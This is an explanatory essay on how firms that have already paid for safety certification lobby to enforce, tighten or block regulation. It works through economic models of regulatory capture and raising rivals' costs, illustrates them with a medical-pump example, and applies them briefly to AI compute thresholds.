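# How Firms That Have Already Paid for Compliance Shape AI Regulation

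## What compliance costs, licensing and regulatory capture are

Governments require many products to pass a safety check before they can be sold, and the manufacturer usually pays for it. Suppose a company has spent two years and several million dollars getting a medical pump certified, and a competitor starts selling a similar pump for less without a certificate. The company complains to the regulator and asks it to stop the sales. Stopping them would benefit the company by removing a cheaper rival, and would also benefit patients if certification separates safe pumps from dangerous ones. An official reading the complaint cannot tell which result the company wants, and it may well want both.

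Economists and political scientists discuss such requests under the term regulatory capture, which means regulation steered away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry. Much depends on the kind of cost the company has paid and the legal force of its certificate.

### What a firm pays to comply

The OECD (2014), an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, counts as compliance costs both what businesses spend to do what a rule requires and what the government spends to administer and enforce it. Business costs cover paperwork, staff time, equipment, materials and outside services such as laboratory testing. Competition between firms depends on these business costs and on the sales a firm loses while it waits for approval.

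A fixed cost does not grow with output. A certificate, for example, costs the same whether the firm sells a hundred pumps or a hundred thousand. A marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, including the sterility test if every pump needs one. A sunk cost is money the firm has already paid and cannot recover, such as the fee for a finished laboratory test. The cost of a certificate can be both fixed and sunk. Robert Pindyck's *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (2005) uses "fixed" more narrowly, for continuing expenses that end when the firm shuts down, such as a yearly audit.

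Pindyck uses a numerical example to show why the difference between an unrecoverable up-front cost and a recurring charge matters to a newcomer. One firm already serves a market, and a second is deciding whether to enter for two periods. In the second period demand will either double or vanish, with equal odds. If the newcomer enters, it earns about 11.1 in the first period and then either 44.4 or nothing, for an expected total of 33.3, so it will enter if the up-front cost is below 33.3, or 16.7 a period. If it instead faces a charge each period, it can close when demand vanishes and pay only once. It then expects to pay one and a half charges, and will accept a charge of up to 22.2 a period. Uncertainty further discourages entry if the newcomer can postpone the decision. With an up-front cost of 33.3, waiting a period is worth 5.6, while entering at once is worth nothing.

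The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to safety rules. A certification that a start-up must buy before it has customers deters it more than an annual audit with the same average cost. Pindyck follows the economist Joe Bain and counts such a cost as an entry barrier when the newcomer must still pay it, the incumbent (the firm already in the market) has already paid it, and it is large enough to let the incumbent raise its price without attracting new competitors.

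The effect on the whole economy is less clear. New and young firms' share of employment has fallen by six percentage points in selected OECD countries since 2004, and the OECD lists the fixed costs of regulation among the likely causes. An OECD working paper, *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, compares American states over time and associates the rise in regulatory costs since 2012 with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in young firms' share of workers. This correlation is modest and does not establish cause, and the two figures are hard to compare because they cover different places and years.

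### Certificates and licenses

Certification is a finding by a regulator or approved body that a product or firm meets a standard, as when a laboratory confirms that a kettle is electrically safe. Licensing forbids an activity without prior government permission, as when doctors need a medical license to practice. The names do not always match these definitions. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, describes an Illinois law that stopped unregistered people from calling themselves registered physical therapists but let them continue to practice physical therapy. Conversely, according to the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), some occupations have "certified" in their title although nobody may do the work without the certificate, which makes it a license.

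The same holds for products. If the law bans selling pumps without a certificate, the certificate works as a license, and a competitor that sells uncertified pumps is breaking the law. If certification is voluntary, the competitor is doing nothing illegal, and a certified company that wants to stop it must ask for a new rule.

### Four things a firm can ask for

| Request | In the pump example | Who bears the new cost |
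|---|---|---|
| Enforce the existing rule | Stop the sale of uncertified pumps | Firms that ignored the rule |
| Tighten it | Require a longer trial before certification | Anyone who has not yet met the higher standard |
| Relax or delay it | Drop one of the tests, or postpone the deadline | No firm, but early compliers lose their lead |
| Extend it | Cover pumps for home use, now exempt | Makers of the exempt pumps |

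Enforcement is the easiest request to defend, since legislators have already approved the rule. If a firm asks for a tighter rule instead, the details determine who bears the cost. When the new rule requires a longer trial but lets products already on sale keep their certificates, newcomers bear the whole added cost, and the incumbent has raised its rivals' costs by more than its own.

A firm may also ask regulators to keep one rule and drop another. It has already paid for its certificate, so it loses nothing by defending that requirement, but the annual audit costs money every year, and the firm may lobby to end it. A single bill can also combine opposite requests. A federal law that preempts, or displaces, state laws can tighten the rules in states that had none and relax them in states that had strict ones.

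Requests to extend a rule depend on where legislators set its boundary. Several AI laws and proposals use a compute threshold, so that the rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP posed systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26. Legislators like the measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can fully measure a model's abilities until the model exists, and because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford to train at that scale.

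The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that governments should concentrate on the few firms at the frontier, whose work they can follow without creating a huge new bureaucracy. But Ball objects to thresholds that attach to models. As the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the leading firms today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Many thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which owed their abilities to further training after the initial run. Ball would instead regulate the firm as a whole, through certification. Developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their systems.

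### Who regulation serves

For most of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as a benevolent planner's way of correcting market failures, according to Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) proposed instead that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. His argument starts from unequal stakes. If a rule costs each consumer a few dollars a year, consumers have little reason to study it, but the few producers who collect those dollars have a strong reason to organize. Politicians need votes and money, which organized producers can supply.

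Stigler also explained why an industry would prefer a barrier to entry over a cash subsidy. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in direct payments would have pleased the industry as much. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy* (Rasmusen and Zupan, 1991) models this with a monopolist that earns a profit of 8 until ten rivals are able to enter. A subsidy open to all firms leaves the monopolist with nothing, because entry drives the price down until the gain is gone. Government purchases at the market price also leave it with nothing. Shutting out the entrants preserves the profit of 8. A partial barrier can charge each entrant either a flat sum or an amount that grows with its sales.

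Licenses fit the theory well, since practicing without one is a crime, but Stigler's own evidence on them was thin. Across eleven occupations, he tested whether states licensed an occupation sooner where it was larger or more concentrated in big cities, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. He also observed that small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market, which complicates the expectation that the largest firms win. Oil import quotas, for example, equaled 11.4 percent of daily consumption for the smallest refiners and 3.8 percent for the largest. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified it with the idea ever since. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

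In Sam Peltzman's 1976 article "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation", the regulator seeks support from both consumers and producers. Political support, M(p, π), falls as the price p rises, because consumers object, and rises with industry profit π. The regulator lets the price rise until another small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would win among producers. The industry benefits, but the price stays below the monopoly price it would choose for itself. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a small cut from there costs producers almost nothing and still pleases consumers.

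In a retrospective for ProMarket's collection, Peltzman found that capture theory poorly explains how regulation begins. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist new agencies. Once an agency exists, firms learn how to deal with it, and they stand to lose what they invested in learning if the system changes. A firm can therefore fight a rule before it passes and defend it ten years later with the same motives.

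Bruce Yandle describes a similar puzzle in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). As a White House economist reviewing proposed regulations, he expected businesses to welcome the removal of costly rules, but he met industry representatives who feared he might succeed in removing them. He named his explanation after the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors. The two groups need never meet, and a politician can serve both while speaking only of the Baptists. In a later paper, *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, Yandle adds that consumer and environmental groups may not know an industry well enough to see how a rule affects competition. The Baptists may still be right about the harm even if the bootleggers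 profit from the law.

By the 2007–2009 financial crisis, commentators were blaming capture for almost any regulatory failure. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) responded with a stricter definition, under which industry must, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Showing that industry benefits is not enough. The economist Kip Viscusi had noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard once they had met it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss criticize this inference because inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support could equally explain why the standard lasted.

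They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off with it than without it. The distinction depends on a rule's effects, so a rule written entirely to please an industry can still count as only weakly captured. Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter say they suspect strong capture is far less common than weak capture. They present this as a judgment drawn from a set of mostly American case studies.

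Carpenter and Moss also amend Stigler's account, which worried about firms that obtain regulation. They argue that much of the capture that alarmed people in recent decades was "corrosive", meaning that firms got rules weakened or left unenforced, sometimes by having a lenient federal agency override stricter state law. They expect corrosive capture to be easier to organize, because lower costs help every firm in an industry, while an entry barrier helps some and hurts others. If they are right, industry associations will more often ask for relief from regulation, and requests for stricter rules will more often come from particular firms.

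So a captured rule may be too strict, requiring tests that the hazard does not justify, or too weak to prevent the harm. It may also be poorly targeted. Stigler reports that in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railroad station carry twice the payload of trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Poorly targeted rules can also have innocent causes. Yandle describes regulators who made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a plant-wide target would have achieved as much for less. He suggests that officials like uniform rules because they are easy to check and hard to get wrong. Ball's aging compute threshold is a similar case. If it ends up covering small developers, it burdens them as heavily as a deliberate barrier would, but by Carpenter and Moss's definition it becomes capture only if larger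 firms worked to keep it in place.

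## Why a firm that has paid for certification wants it enforced

A company can profit from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. The large firm loses the most money because it sells the most units, and it recovers its losses only if its rivals leave. Raising rivals' costs works faster because the rivals cut their output, so the large firm can immediately charge more or sell more, even if the rivals stay in business. The paper's examples of this strategy include boycotts, exclusive contracts, advertising races and regulation. It notes that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

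They also show that the strategy is profitable if, with the large firm's output held fixed, its rivals' higher costs raise the price it can charge by more than its own average cost rises. The price rises most when customers have no good substitute. If all customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the firm gains nothing, however much its rivals' costs rise.

According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (2015), the economist Sharon Oster was the first to formalize the idea that a firm might use regulation to raise its competitors' variable costs. Her example, in *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups* (1982), was American brand-name drug makers, which lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would put generic producers at a disadvantage. Hviid and Olczak extend the argument to fixed costs, such as the price of a certificate.

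### Two pump makers and one certificate

Suppose two companies make the same medical pump at a cost of 10 dollars per pump. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is thousands of pumps sold. Each company chooses how many pumps to make, taking the other's output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. If the companies' unit costs are c₁ and c₂, the first makes (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3 thousand pumps, and its profit is the square of that number, in thousands of dollars over the whole life of a certificate. With both costs at 10, each company makes 30 thousand pumps, the price is 40, and each earns 900. A company alone in the market would make 45 thousand, charge 55 and earn 2,025.

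Legislators now propose to require a certificate that costs 1,200. Two certified companies could not both survive, because neither would earn enough from a shared market to cover the cost. Even a company sure to survive would oppose the rule, because it would earn 2,025 − 1,200 = 825, less than the 900 it earns with no rule.

Suppose the rule passes anyway and one company, the incumbent, pays 1,200 for certification. If regulators enforce the rule, the rival leaves, since it will not spend 1,200 to earn 900, and the incumbent earns 2,025. If they do not, the rival goes on selling uncertified pumps and the incumbent earns 900. Enforcement is therefore worth 1,125 to the incumbent. These earnings are before the cost of certification, which the table subtracts wherever the company has paid it.

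| | Rule in force | No rule, or no enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Company has not yet paid | 825 if it pays and survives | 900 |
| Company has paid | 825 | −300 |

The company stood to lose 75 when the rule was proposed, but it would now lose 1,125 if the rule went unenforced. It will lobby much harder to keep the rule than it did to prevent it, though its opinion of pump safety may not have changed. This fits Peltzman's observation that industries resist new agencies and later defend them.

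The incumbent also has a fair complaint, because it obeyed the law and ended up 300 worse off than if it had closed, while the company that ignored the law earns 900. If firms expect regulators to tolerate this, none of them will pay for a certificate next time, and the rule will protect nobody. Regulators therefore have a reason, unrelated to the incumbent's profits, to grant its request.

### The price of the certificate

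Once the incumbent has paid for its certificate, the price matters to it only because it affects the rival. Any price above 900 keeps the rival out, so the incumbent gains the same 1,125 from enforcement whether a certificate costs 1,000 or 10,000. At 800, the rival pays, keeps a profit of 100 and stays in the market, so the incumbent still earns 900 and gains nothing from enforcement.

Hviid and Olczak's analysis qualifies this result. If the incumbent can commit to making 45 thousand pumps, perhaps by signing long-term supply contracts, the rival's best reply is to make 22.5 thousand and earn 506.25. A certificate costing 800 would then keep it out. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm can signal such a commitment by raising costs that it must bear itself, because no firm would do so if it planned only to keep sharing the market. An incumbent that paid for certification years ago bears no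 new cost when regulators act, so its lobbying is a weaker signal of commitment.

Some companies that have not yet paid for certification will favor the rule. By Hviid and Olczak's reasoning, a firm that expects to be the survivor will accept a higher fixed cost, up to the extra profit it would make by having the market to itself, which is 1,125 here. If the certificate costs 1,000, the firm would earn 1,025 alone instead of 900 in a shared market. It needs some reason to be confident of surviving, such as a head start on the testing.

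The firm that survives may be the less efficient producer. If the rival could make pumps for 5 dollars instead of 10, it would earn about 1,111 in competition with the incumbent, still less than the 1,200 a certificate costs. Enforcement would then remove the cheaper manufacturer, and it would be worth even more to the incumbent, about 1,222.

A certificate is more likely to drive a rival out of a small market. If the market were half as large, each company would earn 450, and the rival could no longer afford the 800 certificate. Something similar seems to have happened with generic drugs. *Quality Regulation and Competition* (2018) attributes a 13 percent fall in the number of products and a 12 percent rise in prices, mostly among drugs with small markets, to mandatory quality certification.

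The incentive weakens quickly as the number of companies grows. Three identical pump makers would each earn about 506, and four would each earn 324. Removing one of four is worth 182 to each of the others, compared with 1,125 for removing the only rival. When several companies are certified, they also all benefit from enforcement, so each may leave the lobbying to the others.

### Costs that grow with output

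Some rules add a cost to every unit, such as a sterility test for each pump. If a rule adds 15 to the rival's unit cost and nothing to the incumbent's, the rival cuts its output from 30 to 20 thousand, the price rises from 40 to 45, and the incumbent earns 1,225. If the rule adds 15 to both, the incumbent earns 625, less than before the rule. In general, the incumbent gains only if the rule raises the rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as the incumbent's.

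Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, applied here to two firms, the incumbent gains only if the price rises by more than its own cost does. If the incumbent kept its output at 30 thousand, each extra dollar of cost for the rival would raise the price by only 50 cents, because the rival would sell less and absorb the rest. The rival's cost must therefore rise more than twice as fast as the incumbent's.

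The loss in the equal-cost case depends on the assumption that no other company can enter. *Lobbying for Regulation Reform by Industry Leaders* (Matsumura and Yamagishi, 2016) studies a market where incumbents have already paid to enter and newcomers can still join. Newcomers enter until the price just covers their costs, so fewer enter when a rule raises everyone's unit cost equally. If demand is a straight line, as in the pump market, the price then rises by exactly the added cost, and the incumbents neither gain nor lose. If the demand curve flattens as sales grow, the price rises by more than the added cost, and the incumbents gain.

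The incumbent's success also depends on how hard its rival resists. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats lobbying as an auction. Each company will spend up to the amount it stands to gain or lose, consumers are too scattered to take part, and the higher bidder wins. A rule then passes only if it raises the industry's total profit. Enforcement of the 1,200 certificate passes, since the incumbent would spend up to 1,125 and the rival no more than 900. The rule that adds 15 to only the rival's unit cost fails, because the incumbent gains 325 and the rival loses 500.

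In such an auction, potential newcomers are easier to exclude than established rivals. A newcomer that still had to spend 600 on a factory would lose a profit of only 300 if excluded, so it would spend at most 300 to stop the rule. An established rival has already built its factory, so it would spend up to 900. Salop and colleagues therefore call blocking new entrants a "better buy". The auction is a deliberate simplification, and they caution that actual outcomes depend on political institutions they do not model.

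### Why the incumbent's support does not reveal the danger

The results so far hold whether or not uncertified pumps are dangerous. Suppose each uncertified pump does h dollars of harm to patients, which hospitals ignore when they buy pumps, and certified pumps do none. When regulators enforce the 1,200 certificate, buyers lose 787.5 because they buy fewer pumps at a higher price, the rival loses 900, and the incumbent gains 1,125, for a combined loss of 562.5. Enforcement also removes 30 thousand uncertified pumps, which prevents harm of 30h. It benefits society only if 30h exceeds 562.5, so h must exceed $18.75.

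The incumbent gains 1,125 at every value of h. Enforcement leaves society about 412 worse off if h is 5 and about 937 better off if h is 50, but the incumbent lobbies equally hard in both cases. An official therefore can't infer anything about the danger from the incumbent's support for enforcement alone. The incumbent's profit doesn't count against the rule either, because a regulation can raise both consumer welfare and some producers' profits, as Salop and colleagues point out.

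The incumbent's silence is an equally poor guide to whether enforcement would benefit society. If a certificate cost 800, the rival would pay and stay in the market, so the incumbent would gain nothing by asking for enforcement. Yet enforcement would benefit society if 30h exceeded 800, or h exceeded about 26.7.

Sunk costs also change what is best for society. Before anyone has paid for the 1,200 certificate, the rule is worth adopting only if the harm from all 60 thousand uncertified pumps exceeds the cost of the certificate plus the loss of competition, which requires h to be above about 29.4. Once the incumbent has paid, the rule is worth enforcing if h is at least 18.75. If h is 25, the rule should not have been passed but is now worth enforcing.

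### When one firm's accident damages the whole industry

An incumbent may have a stake in safety itself if customers blame the whole industry for one firm's failure. Suppose uncertified pumps have an h percent chance of causing a scandal, and buyers cannot tell whose pumps are safe. After a scandal, demand falls to P = 70 − Q and each company earns 400 instead of 900. Without enforcement, the incumbent expects to earn 900 − 5h. Enforcement is now worth 1,125 + 5h, so the incumbent will lobby harder for it when uncertified pumps are more dangerous.

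The danger still accounts for only a small part of the gain. At h = 50, enforcement is worth 1,375 to the incumbent, and 1,125 of that comes from removing the rival. If the certificate costs 400, the rival would buy it even if the incumbent committed itself to the larger output. Enforcement then removes nobody and is worth only 5h, which is zero when pumps are harmless and 250 when h is 50. An incumbent's spending in support of a rule is therefore better evidence of danger when its rivals can afford to comply.

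Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this kind of shared damage in the American chemical industry. The harm one company's accident did to other companies increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry formed a body to regulate itself. A firm's interest in its competitors' safety should vary with this harm. The effect can even reverse. If hospitals know which pumps are certified, a scandal over an uncertified one sends them to the incumbent, which then has less reason to want uncertified pumps off the market.

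### What a paid-up company will ask for

A company in the incumbent's position has reason to ask regulators to enforce the existing rule whenever a certificate would cost its rivals more than they could earn with it. It also has reason to oppose delay, because a one-year postponement costs it 225 if the certificate lasts five years and profits arrive evenly. Companies that have not paid have reason to welcome the postponement, so members of the same industry association may disagree about it.

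The incumbent has reason to oppose reforms that make certification cheaper for others. If the government cut the price from 1,200 to 800, the rival could afford to enter, and the incumbent would lose 1,125 even though it had already paid its own fee. Hviid and Olczak conclude that officials who consult established firms about cutting red tape may be asking companies that do not want it cut.

An incumbent's interest in a new standard depends on whether it would have to pay again. If it already has the market to itself, a new standard that costs it another 1,200 cuts its profit from 2,025 to 825 and brings it nothing in return, so it should resist. If a certificate costs 800 and the rival has not yet bought one, the incumbent should favor raising the cost to 1,200 for new applicants only, which is worth 1,125 to it.

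A certified firm's support should also weaken as its certificate nears expiry. A firm that must soon pay the full 1,200 to renew is back in the position of one that has not paid, and would rather have no rule.

### Innovating to move the standard

A company may go further and invent a cheaper way to meet a standard that does not yet exist. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models this in stages. A regulator announces a standard, companies do research to reduce the cost of meeting it, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the companies then compete. A successful inventor can expect a stricter standard, which raises its rivals' costs.

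A stricter standard binds the inventor too. Regulators tend to tighten rules on companies that show tighter rules are feasible, which economists call the ratchet effect, and a company that foresees this may prefer to discover nothing. Some analysts have claimed that American car makers slowed their emissions research in the 1970s for this reason. In the pump market, suppose an invention lets the incumbent meet a stricter test for an extra 5 dollars a pump, while the rival must spend an extra 15. The incumbent's profit rises from 900 to about 1,003, before the cost of the research. If the rival copies the invention and also pays only 5, the incumbent's profit falls to about 803. With no rival, the stricter test would reduce the incumbent's profit from 2,025 to about 1,806, so the incumbent would do better to keep the invention secret.

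Puller's simulations point the same way. A monopolist facing a regulator who is free to revise the standard does no research, and the regulator achieves 83 percent of the possible gain in welfare, compared with 98 percent if it can commit to a standard in advance. With two competing companies, the regulator achieves 99 percent even without a commitment, because a company that does less research risks falling behind its rival. But this depends on the inventor keeping its advantage, and neither company does any research when four-fifths of each invention leaks to the other. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumed costs and demand.

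A regulator who cares about competition can also weaken the incentive. When the rival's compliance costs are only somewhat higher than the inventor's, the regulator in Puller's model relaxes the standard to keep the rival competitive, and the inventor has almost no reason to do more research. The US Department of Energy faced this problem in 1998, when it worried that requiring all refrigerators to be as efficient as the best manufacturer's might raise antitrust concerns. Whirlpool had invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag said that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive advantage.

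The oil company Unocal tried a version of the strategy that relied on patents. In June 1991, it showed the California Air Resources Board research indicating that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline. It did not mention that it had applied for a patent on such gasoline six months earlier. Unocal's research may well have made the air cleaner, but the standard the board adopted overlapped with the patent, so competitors could infringe the patent by complying with the standard. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. In a 2003 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Unocal had concealed its plans so that the board would adopt its formula.

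### Complying early to show that it is cheap

Regulators often do not know how much a stricter rule would cost, and the companies that know have reasons to mislead them. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a company might convince regulators of what it says about the cost by meeting the stricter standard before the law requires it.

Suppose every pump now sold in the example market causes harm of 20, and a new test would eliminate that harm. The incumbent knows whether the test would add 5 or 15 to its unit cost. Either way, the rival's unit cost would rise by 25 more than the incumbent's. A government that weighs profits, buyers' gains and harm would want the test if it adds 5 to the incumbent's cost but not if it adds 15. The incumbent would profit from the rule in either case, earning about 1,344 if the test adds 5 or 1,111 if it adds 15, instead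 of 900. So it would claim that the test adds only 5 whether or not that is true, and the government has no reason to believe it.

Adopting the test early, while the rival does not, is more convincing because it costs money. If the test adds 5, the incumbent gives up about 189 in profit now and gains about 444 after the government imposes the rule. If the test adds 15, it gives up 500 to gain about 211. When the periods before and after the rule are equally long, only a low-cost incumbent will adopt early, so the government can conclude from early adoption that the test is cheap.

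The signal becomes less reliable if the company expects to benefit from the rule for much longer. Once the later period counts for more than about 2.4 times as much as the earlier one, even a high-cost company has a reason to adopt early. Denicolò finds that high-cost companies will then sometimes do so, and the government will sometimes impose a rule that costs society more than it saves. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance" and describes the conditions for the mechanism as restrictive. The government must be undecided enough for the signal to matter, and the company must gain from the rule even though its costs rise.

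Grey's *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* describes a more favorable case, in which a firm invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict rules to take market share from a competitor that has not invested. Under some conditions, the government adopts the rules only because of the lobbying, and society is better off as a result.

Firms can also comply early to prevent a rule rather than to bring one about. In *A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance*, a polluting firm makes a small concession in advance so that an environmental group has less to fight for and lobbies less. Denicolò distinguishes the two motives by whether the firm then campaigns for the rule, since a firm that hopes to prevent it has no reason to do so. Arco, the largest firm in California's gasoline market, had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s. When the state moved to tighten its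 fuel standards, the industry association fought the change, but Arco supported it and asked the state to base the standard on Arco's fuel.

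## Which firms lobby for stricter rules in other industries

In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report which issues they worked on and for whom, so researchers can study what firms ask for. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) used more than 20,000 of these reports and found that large firms support stricter rules more often than small ones. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than firms at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital.

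The two economists also found that, among firms of the same size, those with more fixed capital and debt tend to oppose stricter rules. Whether this contradicts the idea that firms defend rules they have already paid to meet depends on what they spent the money on.

### How a fixed cost can help large firms

In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, firms sell competing varieties of a product and have different production costs. Efficient firms charge less and sell more. Each firm also pays a fixed cost to stay in the market and closes if it cannot cover that cost. When a rule raises the fixed cost by the same amount for every firm, some of the smallest close, and the survivors gain the closed firms' customers in proportion to their own sales. A large firm therefore gains more customers than a small one for the same extra cost.

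Suppose the fixed cost is 100 a year and the average firm earns 200 a year before paying it. If a rule raises the cost to 121, the model implies that about 17 percent of firms close and each survivor earns 10 percent more before paying the fixed cost.

| Earnings before the fixed cost, old rule | Profit under the old rule | Profit under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5 | Closes |
| 150 | 50 | 44 |
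| 210 | 110 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 979 |

The rule leaves the industry's total profit unchanged but moves some of it from smaller firms to larger ones, and the firm that breaks even is slightly larger than average. In the lobbying auction that Salop and colleagues described, the two groups would be willing to spend equal amounts, so the government's preference would decide the result. Macedoni and Weinberger model that preference by giving extra weight to the profits of either large or small firms. If the government favors large firms, it sets stricter rules than it would if it cared only about consumers.

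In this model, a rule that raises every firm's unit cost in the same proportion leaves profits unchanged, so large firms have no reason to ask for an excise tax. The model predicts that they will instead favor rules that require monitoring equipment or testing laboratories. It also predicts that they will lobby harder for strict rules in industries where a few companies make most of the sales.

### Reading lobbying reports by machine

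Lobbying reports name the issue but often omit the company's position, and a keyword search can get that position backwards. One company reported supporting a Senate resolution that would have rejected an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finding on greenhouse gases, so it was opposing regulation. Other reports contain the word "opposition" only because it is in a resolution's title.

Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) explained their method in an earlier version of the paper. They started with about 2.3 million lobbying reports from 1999 to 2020. They kept those on a dozen regulatory subjects, such as environmental law and product standards, and matched them to publicly traded companies, which left 127,850. They read 3,086 reports with explicit wording and found that the company wanted stricter rules in 1,434, opposed them in 387, and had no clear position in 1,265. They trained two programs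 on 70 percent of these hand-sorted reports and tested them on the rest, and the better program classified 86 percent of them correctly.

When they ran that program on the full set, it found a clear position in about 33,000 reports. Only 3 percent of these opposed stricter rules, compared with 21 percent of the hand-sorted reports that took a clear position. The hand-sorted reports covered selected topics, so the shares could differ for that reason, but the program may also have missed a lot of opposition. For the 2026 version, Macedoni and Weinberger report an accuracy of 86 to 87 percent. They checked a separate sample by hand and found no evidence of systematic bias.

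The estimated effect of company size changed a great deal between versions. In the 2024 version, doubling a company's sales went with an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in the probability of support, compared with the 12 points reported in 2026. The newer figure compares companies with equal capital, and the 2024 results already showed that the effect of size grows when capital is held constant. The classification also changed. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its magnitude.

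Some of the finer patterns fit the model. The link between size and support is stronger in concentrated industries, such as beverages and tobacco, and in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys. In the 2024 version, the link was weaker for companies whose products closely resemble their competitors', since they would struggle to earn back a higher fixed cost. It was also weaker for companies that operate at several stages of a supply chain, which may end up paying for rules on their own suppliers. However, the 2024 pattern came mainly from the information and trade sectors, not manufacturing, where one might expect testing and certification to matter most.

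Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, found a less clear relationship between company size and lobbying positions. They used a language model and a map of connections between lobbyists, legislators and bills to infer 279,104 positions that interest groups took on bills between 2009 and 2022. Companies at the 90th percentile of employment were 19.5 percentage points more likely to lobby than those at the 10th. Among companies that did lobby, size made no significant difference to the share of bills they supported. Large companies more often only monitored bills, while smaller ones were slightly more likely to oppose a bill or try to amend one.

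Kim and colleagues count support for any bill, including the many popular ones that cut taxes or loosen rules, while Macedoni and Weinberger count support for stricter regulation. A large company that backs one bill to tighten rules and another to relax them would count as a supporter of both in the first study but would have a mixed record in the second. Still, Kim and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that large companies eagerly support legislation in general.

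### Why owners of expensive plants resist

Macedoni and Weinberger's heavily invested firms differ from the certified pump maker because regulation can make their investments less valuable. A chemical plant is valuable for the chemicals it makes, and a new rule may force its owner to rebuild it. The pump maker's certificate, by contrast, has value only while the law requires one.

Suppose a new rule requires each company in the pump market to refit its factory. The incumbent has specialized machinery and must spend 1,300, while its rival uses general-purpose equipment and must spend only 500. The rival will pay, because it can earn 900 even if it has to share the market. The incumbent will not, because 900 does not cover its refit. It closes, even though it is the larger investor, and the rival earns 2,025 alone.

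The 2024 results support this explanation. Fixed capital reduced a company's support for regulation less when the company could easily put its assets to other uses or operated in more lines of business. Companies with more intangible capital, such as software and know-how, were more likely to support stricter rules. Debt had the opposite effect, perhaps because it makes a refit harder to finance.

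Neither version of the paper measures what a company has already spent on compliance. The capital figures come from balance sheets, which list a testing laboratory and a blast furnace under the same heading. The paper also does not separate requests to enforce an existing rule from requests to tighten it, though an incumbent can favor one and oppose the other. The results support the claim that size matters, but they do not directly test whether a company's position changes once it has paid for a certificate.

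### Asking for a ban on one's own product

Companies have also used regulation to protect newly patented products by removing older ones whose patents have expired. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that it said was too dangerous for the environment. Syngenta had been the pesticide's only seller while it held the patent. Perlman argues in *For Safety or Profit?* that the company's motive was strategic. Once a patent expires, generic producers can sell the same chemical cheaply. If regulators ban it, farmers have to buy something else, and the original company may have a newer, patented product to sell them.

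Perlman studied American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015 and found that they tightened more on older, less profitable products. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. In petitions to regulators, companies also asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. Congressional testimony showed that innovative companies had long sought pesticide laws that made it easier to eliminate generic competitors.

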